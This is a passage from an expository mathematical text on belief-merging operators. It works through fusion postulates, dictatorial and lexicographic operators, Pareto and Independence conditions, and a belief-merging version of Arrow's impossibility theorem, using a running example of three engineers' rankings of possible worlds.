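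The sum-pseudoprojective operator breaks ties using the agents' actual rankings. It satisfies ESF6 because any worlds open to everyone are among the dictator's top worlds and have the highest sums there. However, a world that two subgroups both select can be lost when they join. Under q, Ana and Ben as a pair select 01, since Ben comes last and dictates to Ana. Carla alone selects both 11 and 01. All three together select only 11, although both subgroups selected 01. Ben's ranking decides the result in the pair, but in the full group it is only one term in a sum, and Ana's larger margin outweighs it.

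That example does not violate the weaker ESF8W, because Carla's selection included 11, but ESF8W fails in a society of four. Suppose another engineer, Dan, has the same ranking as Ben and comes just before Carla. Ana and Ben still select only 01 under q. Dan and Carla also select only 01, since the sums break Carla's tie, favouring 01 by 2 to 1. When the two pairs join, the sums are 3 each and cannot break Carla's tie. The group therefore selects 11 as well as 01, although neither pair selected 11.

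Adding ranks is also why the sum and sum-pseudoprojective operators fail Independence. Suppose Ana swaps 11 and 00, making her ranking 10 > 00 > 11 > 01. She still places 11 above 01, and the other rankings stay the same. But her margin between the two shrinks from two points to one. Ben's point cancels that margin, so both operators now tie 11 with 01.

The max operator is not dictatorial, but it still violates ESF8. Ben places both 11 and 00 two levels below his top world, and Ana places neither more than two levels below hers. The greatest penalty is therefore 2 for both worlds, so Ana and Ben together rank them equally. Carla ranks 11 above 00, but her penalties of 0 and 1 are too small to change either maximum, so the three engineers together also rank the worlds equally.

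### A dictatorial fusion operator

None of the four dictatorial operators in the table satisfies both ESF6 and ESF7, so none is a fusion operator, even if ESF8W replaces ESF8. In the 2016 version of their paper, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez say they have no example of a dictatorial fusion operator, even with ESF8W in place of ESF8, but conjecture that one exists. The abstract of the 2017 journal version does not mention an example. The lexicographic operator is an example, and the proof is short.

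For any two worlds, the deciding agent is the last agent in the society who is not indifferent between them, and the group adopts that agent's comparison. If every agent is indifferent, so is the group.

The lexicographic operator always produces a total preorder, because breaking the ties of one total preorder by another gives a total preorder, and the operator repeats that step once for each further agent. The group ranking depends only on the agents' states and their order, so equivalent profiles have the same group ranking. The operator therefore satisfies ESF1 to ESF4 by the representation theorem. The other postulates follow from the equivalent conditions on the group ranking.

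- ESF5: a lone agent's ranking is also the group ranking. Two different rankings disagree about some pair of worlds, and a constraint that allows only that pair gives different results.
- ESF6: suppose some worlds are open to every agent. Take one of them, w, and a world v that at least one agent rules out. Everyone ranks w at least as high as v, and someone ranks it strictly higher, so there is a deciding agent, who must favour w. The worlds open to everyone therefore rank above all others, and they tie with one another because every agent ties them.
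- ESF7: split the society into two subgroups that both rank w at least as high as v. If the whole society has a deciding agent for this pair, that agent is also the deciding agent in their own subgroup, because everyone later in the order is indifferent. The subgroup does not rank v above w, so the agent must favour w, and the whole society does too. If there is no deciding agent, the society ties the two worlds.
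- ESF8: suppose in addition that one subgroup ranks w strictly above v. Then someone is not indifferent, so the society has a deciding agent. By the argument for ESF7, that agent favours w, and the society ranks w strictly above v.

The last agent is a dictator, because it decides whenever it has a strict preference. The operator is therefore a dictatorial fusion operator, which proves the conjecture. It also satisfies Independence, because finding the deciding agent for two worlds requires only the agents' comparisons of those two. Its column in the table above would read "yes" in every row.

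The lexicographic operator differs from the sum-pseudoprojective operator in how Carla's arrival affects Ben. Under the lexicographic operator, Ben overrules Ana when the two are paired, and he still overrules her after Carla joins wherever Carla is indifferent. Carla's arrival doesn't change the order of priority between Ben and Ana, so it can't reverse a conclusion that she doesn't oppose.

Every agent has some influence under this operator, but it falls quickly from one agent to the next. Ana's comparison of two worlds matters only if Carla and Ben both tie them. Of the 75 rankings of four worlds, 13 tie any given pair, because the pair then counts as one item and three items have 13 rankings. Carla and Ben both tie the pair in 169 of their 5,625 combinations of rankings, or about 3%. Under the sum-pseudoprojective operator, Ana's ranks enter the calculation whenever Carla ties the pair,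 regardless of Ben's ranking, which happens in 13 of Carla's 75 rankings, or about 17%.

### Why the postulates allow it

A dictatorial fusion operator is possible partly because the newer list of postulates does not require the result to be independent of who holds which beliefs. The older framework uses multisets, which exclude any operator without that independence. The lexicographic operator lacks it, since the group's belief changes from ¬p ∧ q to p ∧ ¬q if Ana and Carla exchange rankings. *On the semantics of merging*, which also works with epistemic states, does not require all merging operations to be commutative (unaffected by the order of the states) and treats the commutative ones as an interesting subclass.

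The older fairness postulate, IC4, would also exclude the lexicographic operator. When two agents' beliefs both satisfy the constraint, IC4 forbids a result that is consistent with one agent's beliefs but not the other's. If Ben and Carla merge their beliefs with no constraint, the operator selects 01, which Carla considers possible and Ben does not.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez drop IC4 because it also excludes reasonable operators. In their example, two travellers, Anne and Bob, choose among four routes. Anne ranks the routes in order from first to fourth, while Bob prefers the fourth and is indifferent among the rest. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez regard the first route as the natural consensus, since it is Anne's favourite and not so bad for Bob. The sum operator selects it, with 3 points against 2, 1 and 1 for the others, but this violates IC4 because the result agrees with Anne's top choice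 and excludes Bob's.

### How many such operators there are

The lexicographic rule was known outside belief merging well before the conjecture. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002) shows that it is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions similar to Arrow's. Velázquez-Quesada uses it, with agents ordered by reliability, to model a form of deliberation.

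Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, shows which rules satisfy Independence and a form of unanimity when rankings may contain ties. For a fixed society and at least three alternatives, they are exactly the rules under which a fixed sequence of individuals decides the ranking, each breaking the ties left by those before. Unanimity here means that if everyone ranks one alternative at least as high as another, society does too. The sequence need not include everyone, and if it is empty, society ties all the alternatives.

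With three engineers, there are 16 such sequences. The projective operator corresponds to the sequence containing only Carla, and the lexicographic operator to the sequence Carla, Ben, Ana. The other three operators correspond to none of the sequences, because the linearised and quasi-linearised operators break ties that everyone shares and the sum-pseudoprojective operator violates Independence.

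Eisermann also considers strong unanimity, which adds that society must strictly prefer the first alternative if at least one individual does. The sequence must then include everyone, which leaves six rules for three engineers, one for each order. A fusion operator that keeps a lone agent's ranking unchanged satisfies strong unanimity. This follows from adding agents one at a time and applying ESF7 and ESF8 at each step. If the operator also satisfies Independence, it must follow one of these six rules in every society of three.

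The postulates that connect different societies reduce the six orders to two. By ESF2, either the later member has priority in every pair or the earlier member does. Suppose the later member has priority, but the three engineers follow the order Carla, Ana, Ben. Under the constraint q, Ana and Ben as a pair then select 01, and Carla alone selects both 11 and 01. ESF7 requires the three to keep 01, but because Carla is indifferent between 11 and 01, they follow Ana and select only 11. The same conflict arises whenever a larger society reverses the priority that two of its members have as a pair. This leaves only the orders from last agent to first and from first agent to last, and both make the operator dictatorial.

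## Dictatorship, Pareto and unanimity

All five dictatorial operators satisfy the Pareto condition, although they differ on most of the other postulates. Every dictatorial operator satisfies it, because Pareto conditions protect views shared by all the agents, including the dictator, and so never require the group to contradict the dictator.

### The Pareto postulate

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez state the Pareto condition in terms of beliefs. An agent excludes information that is inconsistent with the agent's beliefs. In their postulate, E′ is an epistemic state whose belief base is the information to exclude.

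- ESF-P: if the conjunction of all the B(∇(Eᵢ, E)) is consistent, and each B(∇(Eᵢ, E)) is inconsistent with B(E′), then B(∇(Φ, E)) is inconsistent with B(E′).

Each B(∇(Eᵢ, E)) is what agent i alone would believe after accepting the constraint. If these revised beliefs are compatible with one another, the group must exclude any piece of information that every agent excludes.

For a basic operator, ESF-P is equivalent to the ranking condition in the previous section, under which the group ranks w > v whenever every agent does. Here, an agent's ranking is the one the operator assigns to that agent alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the corresponding condition in Arrow's theorem Weak Pareto.

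To derive the ranking condition from ESF-P, suppose every agent ranks w > v, and take a constraint whose only models are w and v. Each agent individually selects only w, so their revised beliefs are compatible and all exclude v. By ESF-P, the group also excludes v. Since the group must select something, it selects only w and therefore ranks w > v.

For the other direction, suppose the agents' revised beliefs are compatible and all exclude B(E′). Compatibility means that there is a world w that every agent selects. If the group selected a model v of B(E′), the constraint would allow v but no agent would select it. Every agent would therefore rank w > v, and by the ranking condition the group would too, which contradicts its selection of v.

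Strict agreement among all agents is fairly rare. Ana, Ben and Carla do not all strictly rank any of the six pairs of worlds in the same order, so the Pareto condition rules out none of the 75 possible group rankings for their profile. Of those 75 rankings, 31 place a given world w strictly above another world v, so all three engineers rank w strictly above v in 31³, or 29,791, of the 421,875 possible profiles. They all rank v strictly above w in equally many, so the condition settles a given pair of worlds in about 14% of profiles.

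### Dictatorship implies Pareto

Every dictatorial operator satisfies ESF-P. Suppose that k is a dictator and that every agent's revised beliefs, including k's, exclude B(E′). The merged beliefs entail k's revised beliefs, so they also exclude B(E′). This proof does not use ESF1 to ESF4, so it also applies to dictatorial operators that have no group ranking.

The converse is false, and the sum operator is a counterexample. If every agent ranks w > v, then each gives w at least one more point than v, so w has the larger sum. The sum operator therefore satisfies the Pareto condition, but it has no dictator in any society of two or more agents.

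### Why the agents' beliefs must be compatible

ESF-P applies only when the agents' revised beliefs are jointly consistent. Without this condition, the postulate would forbid some compromises. Suppose Ana merges her beliefs with those of another engineer, Eva, who ranks the worlds 01 > 11 > 00 > 10. Ana's ranking is still 10 > 11 > 00 > 01.

| World | Ana | Eva | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
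| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 01 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ana believes that only the pump failed, and Eva believes that only the valve stuck. The sum operator selects 11, the second choice of both, so the group believes that both parts failed, even though both engineers rule this out.

ESF-P allows this result because Ana's and Eva's beliefs are incompatible. Ana ranks only 10 above 11 and Eva ranks only 01 above it, so no world ranks above 11 for both engineers, and the ranking condition also allows the result. But when the agents' revised beliefs are compatible, any world they all select ranks above every world they all exclude.

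Without this clause, ESF-P would let the group select a world only if at least one agent would select it alone. The sum and max operators, which look for a compromise and both select 11 here, would then violate the postulate. Every dictatorial operator would still satisfy it, because the proof above never uses the clause.

But the stricter condition would not force dictatorship. An operator that adopts whichever agent's ranking is closest to the others' always selects what some agent would select alone, but the agent it follows depends on the profile. The clause also makes no difference when the constraint allows only two worlds. If every agent excludes the same world, they all select the other, so their beliefs are compatible.

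In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis study a similar condition without a compatibility clause. Their postulate Disj requires the merged beliefs to entail the disjunction of the agents' belief bases whenever this disjunction is consistent with the constraint. They show that, under the same proviso, this is equivalent to excluding every world that is inconsistent with every belief base.

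Whether a group should satisfy Disj depends on what it is merging. Everaere and colleagues describe John, who wants to go to a sushi bar and then watch a movie, and Mary, who wants to eat risotto and then go to the theatre. Disj would rule out sushi followed by the theatre, a reasonable compromise. But if several physicians each propose a prescription for the same patient, mixing the prescriptions could be harmful. The postulate is appropriate when one of the agents is assumed to be right. If either Ana or Eva is right, exactly one part failed, and the sum operator's compromise is certainly wrong.

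An operator can satisfy Disj without having a dictator. One operator that Everaere and colleagues discuss selects the worlds that satisfy the most belief bases. For Ana and Eva, it selects 10 and 01, so the group keeps their shared belief that exactly one part failed. Another operator selects the worlds that differ from the agents' beliefs on the fewest atomic sentences in total. All four worlds have a total of 2, so it selects all of them and the group loses the shared belief. Both operators satisfy the older postulates IC0 to IC8, but only the first satisfies Disj.

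When agents have full rankings, Disj can conflict with dictatorship. Suppose an inspection shows that the valve did not fail, which contradicts Carla's belief base but not Ana's or Ben's. Disj then requires the group to believe that only the pump failed. But if Carla were a dictator and her fallback view were that neither part failed, the group would have to adopt her view. ESF-P avoids this conflict because it depends on what each agent would believe after accepting the constraint, whereas Disj depends only on what they believed before.

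### Unanimity

The exact statement of Unanimity is also about beliefs.

- ESF-U: if all the agents in a society have the same epistemic state, then B(∇(Φ, E)) ≡ B(∇(Eᵢ, E)) for every agent i and every constraint E.

For a basic operator, this means the group ranking of such a profile is the ranking the operator assigns to any one agent alone. Constraints with two models are again enough to prove the equivalence.

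Unanimity restricts an operator only when all the agents have the same ranking, which three engineers do in only 75 of their 421,875 profiles. It therefore does not imply Pareto. For example, an operator that adopts the agents' ranking when they all have the same one, and otherwise uses the fixed order 11 > 10 > 01 > 00, satisfies Unanimity but not Pareto. Ana and Ben have different rankings, so as a pair they would get the fixed order, which places 11 above 10 although both rank 10 above 11.

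Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that a basic operator satisfying both Unanimity and Independence also satisfies Pareto. Suppose every agent ranks w > v in some profile. If we replace everyone's state with Ana's, the group has Ana's ranking by Unanimity, so it ranks w > v. The replacement doesn't change how any agent ranks these two worlds, so the group must also have ranked w > v in the original profile, by Independence.

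The postulates about joining subgroups also imply both conditions. ESF7 and ESF8W together imply Pareto. Suppose that under some constraint every agent alone selects w and none selects v. As agents join the group one at a time, ESF7 ensures that the group keeps selecting w, because both the existing group and the newcomer select it. Their selections therefore always overlap, so by ESF8W the enlarged group can select only worlds that the existing group or the newcomer selected. Neither selected v, so the enlarged group cannot select it.

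For a basic operator, ESF8W is enough on its own. If the constraint allows only w and v, a group that does not select v must select w, so ESF7 is not needed to keep w in the selection.

ESF2, ESF7 and ESF8 imply Unanimity, again by adding agents one at a time. Suppose a group of agents with the same state selects exactly the worlds that each would select alone. By ESF2, another agent with that state selects the same worlds. By ESF7, the joint selection contains all of these worlds, and by ESF8 it contains no others. The weaker ESF8W can replace ESF8 here, because the union of two identical selections equals their intersection. This is why the max operator satisfies Unanimity although it violates ESF8.

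These implications do not hold in reverse. The sum-pseudoprojective operator, which breaks the dictator's ties using the sum of all the agents' ranks, satisfies Pareto and Unanimity but violates ESF7, ESF8 and ESF8W.

Dictatorship implies Pareto but not Unanimity. The counterexample is the quasi-linearised projective operator from the previous section. Under this operator, three agents who all have Carla's ranking acquire a belief about the pump that none of them would hold alone. The operator also satisfies Pareto and Independence, so those two conditions together do not imply Unanimity.

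A dictatorial operator that satisfies ESF2 can violate Unanimity only by adding beliefs in this way. The merged beliefs must entail the dictator's, and when everyone has the same state, everyone shares the dictator's beliefs. The group therefore keeps every shared belief but may acquire others. Under a strong dictator, it acquires none, because the merged beliefs are equivalent to the dictator's.

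### Strong Pareto

The Pareto condition does not apply if even one agent is indifferent between w and v. The strong Pareto condition requires the group to rank w strictly above v whenever every agent ranks w at least as high as v and at least one ranks it strictly higher.

*On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) expresses this condition in terms of beliefs. If the agents' revised beliefs are jointly consistent, the merged beliefs must entail their conjunction. The group must then exclude whatever any one agent excludes, whereas ESF-P only requires it to exclude what every agent excludes.

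The proof of the equivalence resembles the one for ESF-P. Suppose every agent ranks w at least as high as v, and Ana ranks w strictly higher. When the constraint allows only these two worlds, everyone selects w and Ana rejects v. The conjunction of their revised beliefs therefore has w as its only model, and so do the merged beliefs. Conversely, suppose every agent selects w under some constraint, but the group selects a world v that Ana rejects. Then everyone ranks w at least as high as v, and Ana ranks w strictly higher. By strong Pareto, the group ranks w strictly above v, so it could not have selected v.

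Everaere and colleagues pair strong Pareto with the condition that if every agent ranks w at least as high as v, the group must too. They regard the two as minimal conditions for aggregation and use them in place of the counterparts of ESF7 and ESF8, which some of their egalitarian operators violate. ESF7 and ESF8 are more demanding because they apply whenever any two subgroups join, not just when individual agents agree.

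The two conditions separate the operators as follows.

| Operator | Dictatorial | Weak comparisons | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no | yes | yes |
| Max | no | yes | no |
| Projective | yes | yes | no |
| Linearised projective | yes | yes | yes |
| Quasi-linearised projective | yes | no | no |
| Sum-pseudoprojective | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic | yes | yes | yes |

The projective operator fails strong Pareto in the engineers' profile. With Carla as dictator, it ties 10 with 00 because she is indifferent between them, although Ana and Ben both rank 10 higher. The lexicographic operator places 10 above 00. It satisfies strong Pareto in every profile because the agent who decides between two worlds is never indifferent between them.

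The linearised projective operator passes because it has already broken the ties in every lone agent's ranking, which is also why it satisfies ESF8. If we compared the result with the agents' actual rankings instead, the operator would fail whenever the fixed order contradicted the preference of the only agents who had one.

The max operator has no dictator but violates strong Pareto. In the engineers' profile, it ties 11 with 00, even though Ana and Carla rank 11 higher and Ben is indifferent. Adding ranks avoids this problem because any one agent's preference changes the total. Strong Pareto thus rules out the max operator but allows the lexicographic operator, under which Carla's strict preferences always prevail.

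Strong Pareto never conflicts with a dictator's strict preferences. It requires the group to rank w above v only if no agent ranks v above w, so in those cases the dictator either ranks w above v or is indifferent. In the engineers' profile, strong Pareto requires both 10 and 11 to rank above 00, which leaves 19 of the 75 group rankings. Carla's dictatorship alone would leave nine. Together, the two conditions leave three rankings, which all rank 00 last and 10 just above it, and differ only in how they order 11 and 01.

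When Carla ties two worlds, strong Pareto often determines how the group must break the tie. In about 63% of the combinations of Ana's and Ben's rankings, at least one of them has a preference and the other does not oppose it, so the group must adopt that preference. In about 3%, both are indifferent too. In the remaining 34%, Ana and Ben disagree, and strong Pareto does not determine whose preference the group adopts.

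Independence removes most of this freedom. By Eisermann's theorem, if an operator satisfies Independence and both conditions in the table, the same agent must prevail whenever Carla is indifferent and the other two disagree. Voting theorists call this arrangement a serial dictatorship. Cato's *Social choice, the strong Pareto principle, and conditional decisiveness* examines the distribution of power under strong Pareto and Independence more generally, including rules whose social preferences are not fully transitive.

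## The impossibility theorem for merging beliefs

Strong Pareto and Independence together put the agents in a fixed order of priority. The ordinary Pareto condition is much weaker, but combining it with Independence still produces a dictator if agents can hold a wide enough variety of rankings. This result is the belief-merging version of Arrow's theorem.

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine the rankings of a finite group of voters into one ranking for society, when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any way. Suppose society ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, and ranks any two options based only on how each voter ranks those two. Then one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences society always adopts.

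Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez translate each part of the theorem as follows.

| Arrow's theorem | Belief merging |
|---|---|
| Options | Possible worlds |
| A voter's ballot | The ranking the operator assigns to an agent alone |
| Society's ranking | The group ranking |
| Voters may rank the options in any way | Standard Domain |
| Society adopts unanimous strict preferences | Pareto |
| Only the rankings of the two options matter | Independence |

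Arrow assumes that society's ranking is transitive. In belief merging, transitivity follows from ESF3 and ESF4, as in the proof of the representation theorem. The requirement of three options is easy to meet because two atomic sentences give four worlds.

### Standard Domain and Independence

The logical form of Standard Domain describes what a single agent would select under two constraints. One allows only the worlds w and v, and the other allows only v and u.

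- ESF-SD: for every agent and any three worlds w, v and u, each row of the table below describes the agent's selections in some epistemic state.

| Selection from w and v | Selection from v and u | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| both | both | w = v = u |
| both | only v | w = v > u |
| only w | both | w > v = u |
| only w | only v | w > v > u |

The last column gives the semantic form. Since w, v and u can be any three worlds in any order, the four rows cover one, three, three and six rankings, which make up all 13 rankings of three worlds. For a basic operator, ESF-SD therefore means that an agent can rank any three worlds in any way. A profile can assign any state to any agent, so the agents' rankings of three worlds can occur in every combination.

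Independence compares two profiles of the same society, Φ and Φ′, in which agent j has the states Eⱼ and Eⱼ′.

- ESF-I: if B(∇(Eⱼ, F)) ≡ B(∇(Eⱼ′, F)) for every agent j and every constraint F such that B(F) ⊢ B(E), then B(∇(Φ, E)) ≡ B(∇(Φ′, E)).

If each agent alone would respond to E, and to every tighter constraint, in the same way in two profiles, then the group must have the same beliefs under E in both.

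For a basic operator, ESF-I is equivalent to the condition that the group's ranking of two worlds depends only on how each agent ranks those two. To derive the ranking condition from ESF-I, suppose every agent ranks w and v the same way in two profiles, and let E allow only these two worlds. A strictly tighter constraint allows a single world, which everyone must accept. Each agent therefore responds to E and to every tighter constraint in the same way in both profiles. By ESF-I, the group makes the same selection from w and v in both, so it ranks them the same way.

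For the other direction, suppose every agent responds to E and to all tighter constraints in the same way in both profiles. For any two worlds that E allows, one of these constraints allows only those two, so each agent ranks them the same way in both profiles. By the ranking condition, the group also ranks them the same way in both profiles, so it selects the same top worlds under E.

### The theorem and its proof

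The main theorem of Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez is that every basic operator satisfying Standard Domain, Pareto and Independence is dictatorial. It appeared in a 2016 preprint and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2017.

The proof considers one finite society and looks for the smallest coalition that can impose its shared comparisons on everyone else.

- A coalition D is decisive for w over v if the group ranks w > v in every profile in which all members of D do.
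- D is decisive if it is decisive for every world over every other.
- D is locally decisive for w over v if the group ranks w > v in every profile in which all members of D do and everyone else ranks v > w.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez define decisive coalitions in terms of beliefs. If all members of a decisive coalition exclude some information, the group must exclude it too, provided that the members' revised beliefs are compatible.

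A coalition can win once without being locally decisive. In the engineers' profile, the sum operator ranks 10 above 11, as Ana and Ben do, while Carla ranks 11 above 10. But if Ana and Ben each put 10 only one level above 11, and Carla put 11 three levels above 10, the operator would rank 11 above 10, by 3 points to 2. Independence rules out this reversal because it makes the group's comparison of two worlds depend only on how each agent orders them. Under Independence, one victory against everyone else would therefore make a coalition locally decisive.

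#### How power over one pair spreads

Suppose D is locally decisive for w over v, and let u be any third world. Two propagation lemmas extend this decisiveness to other pairs of worlds.

The first lemma is that D is decisive for w over u. We start with any profile in which all members of D rank w > u. Standard Domain lets us construct a second profile as follows.

- Members of D rank w > v > u.
- Everyone else ranks v above both w and u, and ranks w and u as in the first profile.

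In the second profile, the group ranks w > v because D is locally decisive for that pair. It ranks v > u by Pareto, since every agent does, so it ranks w > u by transitivity. Every agent ranks w and u the same way in both profiles, so the group also ranks w > u in the first profile by Independence.

The second lemma is that D is decisive for u over v. To prove it, we take any profile in which every member of D ranks u above v and construct the following profile.

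- Members of D rank u > w > v.
- Everyone else ranks w below both u and v, and ranks u and v as in the first profile.

Here the group ranks u > w by Pareto and w > v because D is locally decisive. It therefore ranks u > v by transitivity, and it also does so in the first profile by Independence.

Repeating the two lemmas gives D power over all six ordered pairs of the three worlds.

| D has power for | Lemma | D is decisive for |
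|---|---|---|
| w over v | first | w over u |
| w over v | second | u over v |
| w over u | first | w over v |
| w over u | second | v over u |
| u over v | first | u over w |
| v over u | first | v over w |

The third row strengthens the original assumption, because D prevails on w over v whatever the other agents think. Since u can be any third world, the table covers every pair that includes w or v. For any two other worlds x and y, D is decisive for x over v by the second lemma, and therefore for x over y by the first. A coalition that is locally decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for every pair.

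For example, suppose Carla could always get the group to rank 11 above 10 when Ana and Ben both disagreed. By the lemmas, she would then be a dictator, even though this power seems to cover only the question of whether the valve also stuck if the pump failed.

#### The smallest decisive coalition

The whole society is a decisive coalition by Pareto. The empty coalition is not decisive, because if it were, the group would have to rank both w > v and v > w. Since the society is finite, it has a smallest decisive coalition D, which has at least one member.

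Suppose D has two or more members, one of whom is Ana. By Standard Domain, there is a profile with these rankings.

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | w > v > u |
| The rest of D | v > u > w |
| Everyone outside D | u > w > v |

All members of D rank v > u, so the group does too. There are two possibilities for w and v.

- The group ranks v > w. It then sides with the rest of D against Ana and everyone outside D. By Independence, the rest of D is locally decisive for v over w, and by the lemmas it is decisive.
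- The group ranks w at least as high as v. Since it also ranks v > u, it ranks w > u by transitivity. Ana is the only agent who ranks w > u, and everyone else ranks u > w. By Independence, she is locally decisive for w over u, and by the lemmas she is decisive on her own.

In both cases there is a decisive coalition smaller than D, which contradicts the choice of D. So D has only one member, and the group always adopts that agent's strict comparisons, which makes the agent a dictator in the group ranking. The same argument works for every finite society, so the operator is dictatorial.

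The profile in the table is the one behind Condorcet's voting paradox. If each row stands for one engineer, a majority favours w over v, v over u and u over w, and no ranking can contain all three comparisons. Any group ranking must therefore go against the majority on at least one pair. Independence and the lemmas then imply that whoever prevails over the majority on that pair has power over every pair.

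### What happens without each premise

If we drop any one of the three premises, the theorem no longer holds.

- Without Independence, the sum operator is a counterexample.
- Without Pareto, an operator could leave a lone agent's ranking unchanged but give every larger society the fixed ranking 11 > 10 > 01 > 00. Nobody in a larger society has any influence, so nobody is a dictator.
- Without Standard Domain, an operator could assign each agent either 11 > 10 > 01 > 00 or the reverse, depending on whether the agent's state ranks 11 at least as high as 00. The group could then follow the majority, with the first ranking winning a tied vote. Since an agent's comparison of any two worlds reveals which ranking the agent has, this operator satisfies both Pareto and Independence.

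The proof also needs at least three worlds and a finite society. A single atomic sentence gives only two worlds, and majority voting then satisfies every premise without a dictator. An infinite society may have no smallest decisive coalition, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's other conditions can all hold in such a society without a dictator. ESF-D concerns only finite societies, so this exception does not affect the theorem.

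The theorem doesn't depend on how we represent epistemic states. It applies to Spohn's numerical functions as well as to rankings, because Independence prevents the group from using any numerical information beyond the order of the two worlds being compared.

### Two corollaries and the converse

Other postulates can replace Pareto. For a basic operator, ESF8W implies Pareto, and so does Unanimity combined with Independence. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez therefore derive two corollaries.

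- A basic operator that satisfies Standard Domain, Independence and either ESF8 or ESF8W is dictatorial.
- A basic operator that satisfies Standard Domain, Independence and Unanimity is dictatorial.

By the first corollary, every fusion operator that satisfies Standard Domain and Independence is dictatorial. Standard Domain holds automatically if epistemic states are rankings and the operator leaves a lone agent's ranking unchanged. Such an operator can therefore avoid dictatorship only by violating Independence.

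The converse of the theorem is false. Every dictatorial operator satisfies Pareto, but some violate one of the other premises. The linearised projective operator violates Standard Domain, and the sum-pseudoprojective operator violates Independence. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez leave open exactly which conditions characterise dictatorial operators.

Ties make this question difficult. Mossel and Tamuz (2009) note in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* that if all rankings are strict, a rule satisfies Pareto and Independence exactly when it is dictatorial, because the dictator then settles every comparison. When ties are possible, a dictatorial rule satisfies Independence only if it also handles the dictator's ties suitably.

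Mossel and Tamuz describe the possibilities as chains of command. In their example, a company ranks four alternatives, and its chief executive is the dictator. If she is indifferent between the first two, a subordinate decides, and if he is indifferent too, the first is ranked higher. If she is indifferent between the last two, the other employees take a majority vote. Such a rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if a fixed order determines how the first pair compares with the second when she is indifferent.

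Arrow's conditions require a dictator but still allow an enormous number of rules. By the formulas of Mossel and Tamuz, 6,974,355,405 rules for three voters and four options satisfy them. Nearly all of these resemble the company's rule. When the dictator is indifferent, they place a fixed pair of options above the other two and let the remaining voters decide the order within each pair by an arbitrary rule.

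### Fusion operators must be lexicographic

The postulates about joining subgroups remove nearly all of this freedom. If a fusion operator satisfies Standard Domain and Independence, every society has a dictator, by the first corollary. Suppose Carla is the dictator in a society of two or more members, and that she ranks w and v equally.

When Carla is indifferent between w and v, the society ranks them as the others would without her. We can split the society into Carla and everyone else. If the others as a group rank w at least as high as v, then both subgroups do, so by ESF7 the whole society does too. If the others rank w strictly above v, then by ESF8 so does the whole society.

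The members other than Carla also form a finite society, so the theorem gives them a dictator, who decides whenever Carla is indifferent. Removing each dictator in turn and applying the theorem to those who remain puts all the members in order, and each member breaks the ties left by the earlier ones. If all the members rank two worlds equally, so does the society.

This order could still differ from one society to another, but ESF2 and ESF7 leave only two possible orders, as shown in the comparison of dictatorial operators. A fusion operator that satisfies Standard Domain and Independence must therefore be lexicographic, either from the last agent to the first or from the first to the last. Both operators satisfy all the postulates when a lone agent's ranking stays unchanged. Under that condition, only two of the nearly seven billion rules for three agents and four worlds remain.

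This argument does not use ESF5 or ESF6, but it needs ESF8. The weaker ESF8W would not be enough, because the projective operator satisfies ESF8W, ESF7, Standard Domain and Independence but keeps the dictator's ties.

ESF6 gives another way to reach a similar conclusion, because ESF6 and Independence together imply strong Pareto. Suppose every agent ranks w at least as high as v, and Ana ranks w strictly higher. Replace the state of each agent who ties the two worlds with one whose belief base has exactly the models w and v, and the state of every other agent with one whose belief base has only the model w. By ESF6, w alone is now at the top of the group ranking, so the group ranks w > v. No agent's comparison of w and v has changed, so by Independence the group also ranked w > v before the replacement.

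Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, show what follows from such a condition. They impose three conditions on rules that choose winners from every subset of the options, just as a merging operator selects worlds under every constraint.

- If everyone ranks one option in a subset at least as high as each of the others, and for each of the others someone ranks it strictly higher, the rule chooses only that option.
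- The choice from a subset depends only on how individuals rank the options in it.
- If a subset contains any of the overall winners, the choice from the subset consists of exactly those winners.

If there are at least three options and individuals can rank them in any way, these conditions force a fixed order of individuals, each breaking the ties left by the previous ones, followed by a fixed ranking that settles any remaining ties. ESF6 rules out this final ranking when the options are worlds, because worlds that everyone considers possible must stay tied. So if agents can have any ranking, a basic operator that satisfies ESF6 and Independence follows a fixed order of agents in each society, even if it violates ESF7 and ESF8. But without those two postulates, the order can change when an agent joins or leaves.

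The third condition is ESF3 and ESF4 restricted to cases where there was no constraint before the tightening. Man and Takayama prove that, given the other two conditions, this restricted version implies the full one, so the same result holds for a group whose choices are consistent only in this limited sense.

### Earlier theorems about default reasoning

Well before Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez applied Arrow's theorem to belief merging, Doyle and Wellman (1991) used it in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* to study default reasoning, which draws conclusions that normally hold but that further information may overturn. Many theories of default reasoning rank models by some criterion, such as how few abnormalities they contain, and accept whatever is true in the most preferred ones.

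Different criteria for ranking models can conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Doyle and Wellman asked whether a general rule could combine all such criteria into one ranking. If the criteria are treated as voters and the models as candidates, Arrow's theorem implies that any rule meeting his other conditions has a dictator, a criterion that prevails over all the others.

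Doyle and Wellman also checked whether rankings that come from default rules might be too special for the theorem to apply. A simple default rule recommends believing some sentence R unless there is evidence against it. It ranks belief states that include R first, those that include ¬R second and those with no opinion on R last. Doyle and Wellman took six unrelated sentences, each with its own rule, and constructed three sets of belief states. The six rules rank these three sets in all six possible strict orders, so even simple default rules produce enough variety for Arrow's theorem. In belief merging, Standard Domain provides the variety that the impossibility theorem needs.

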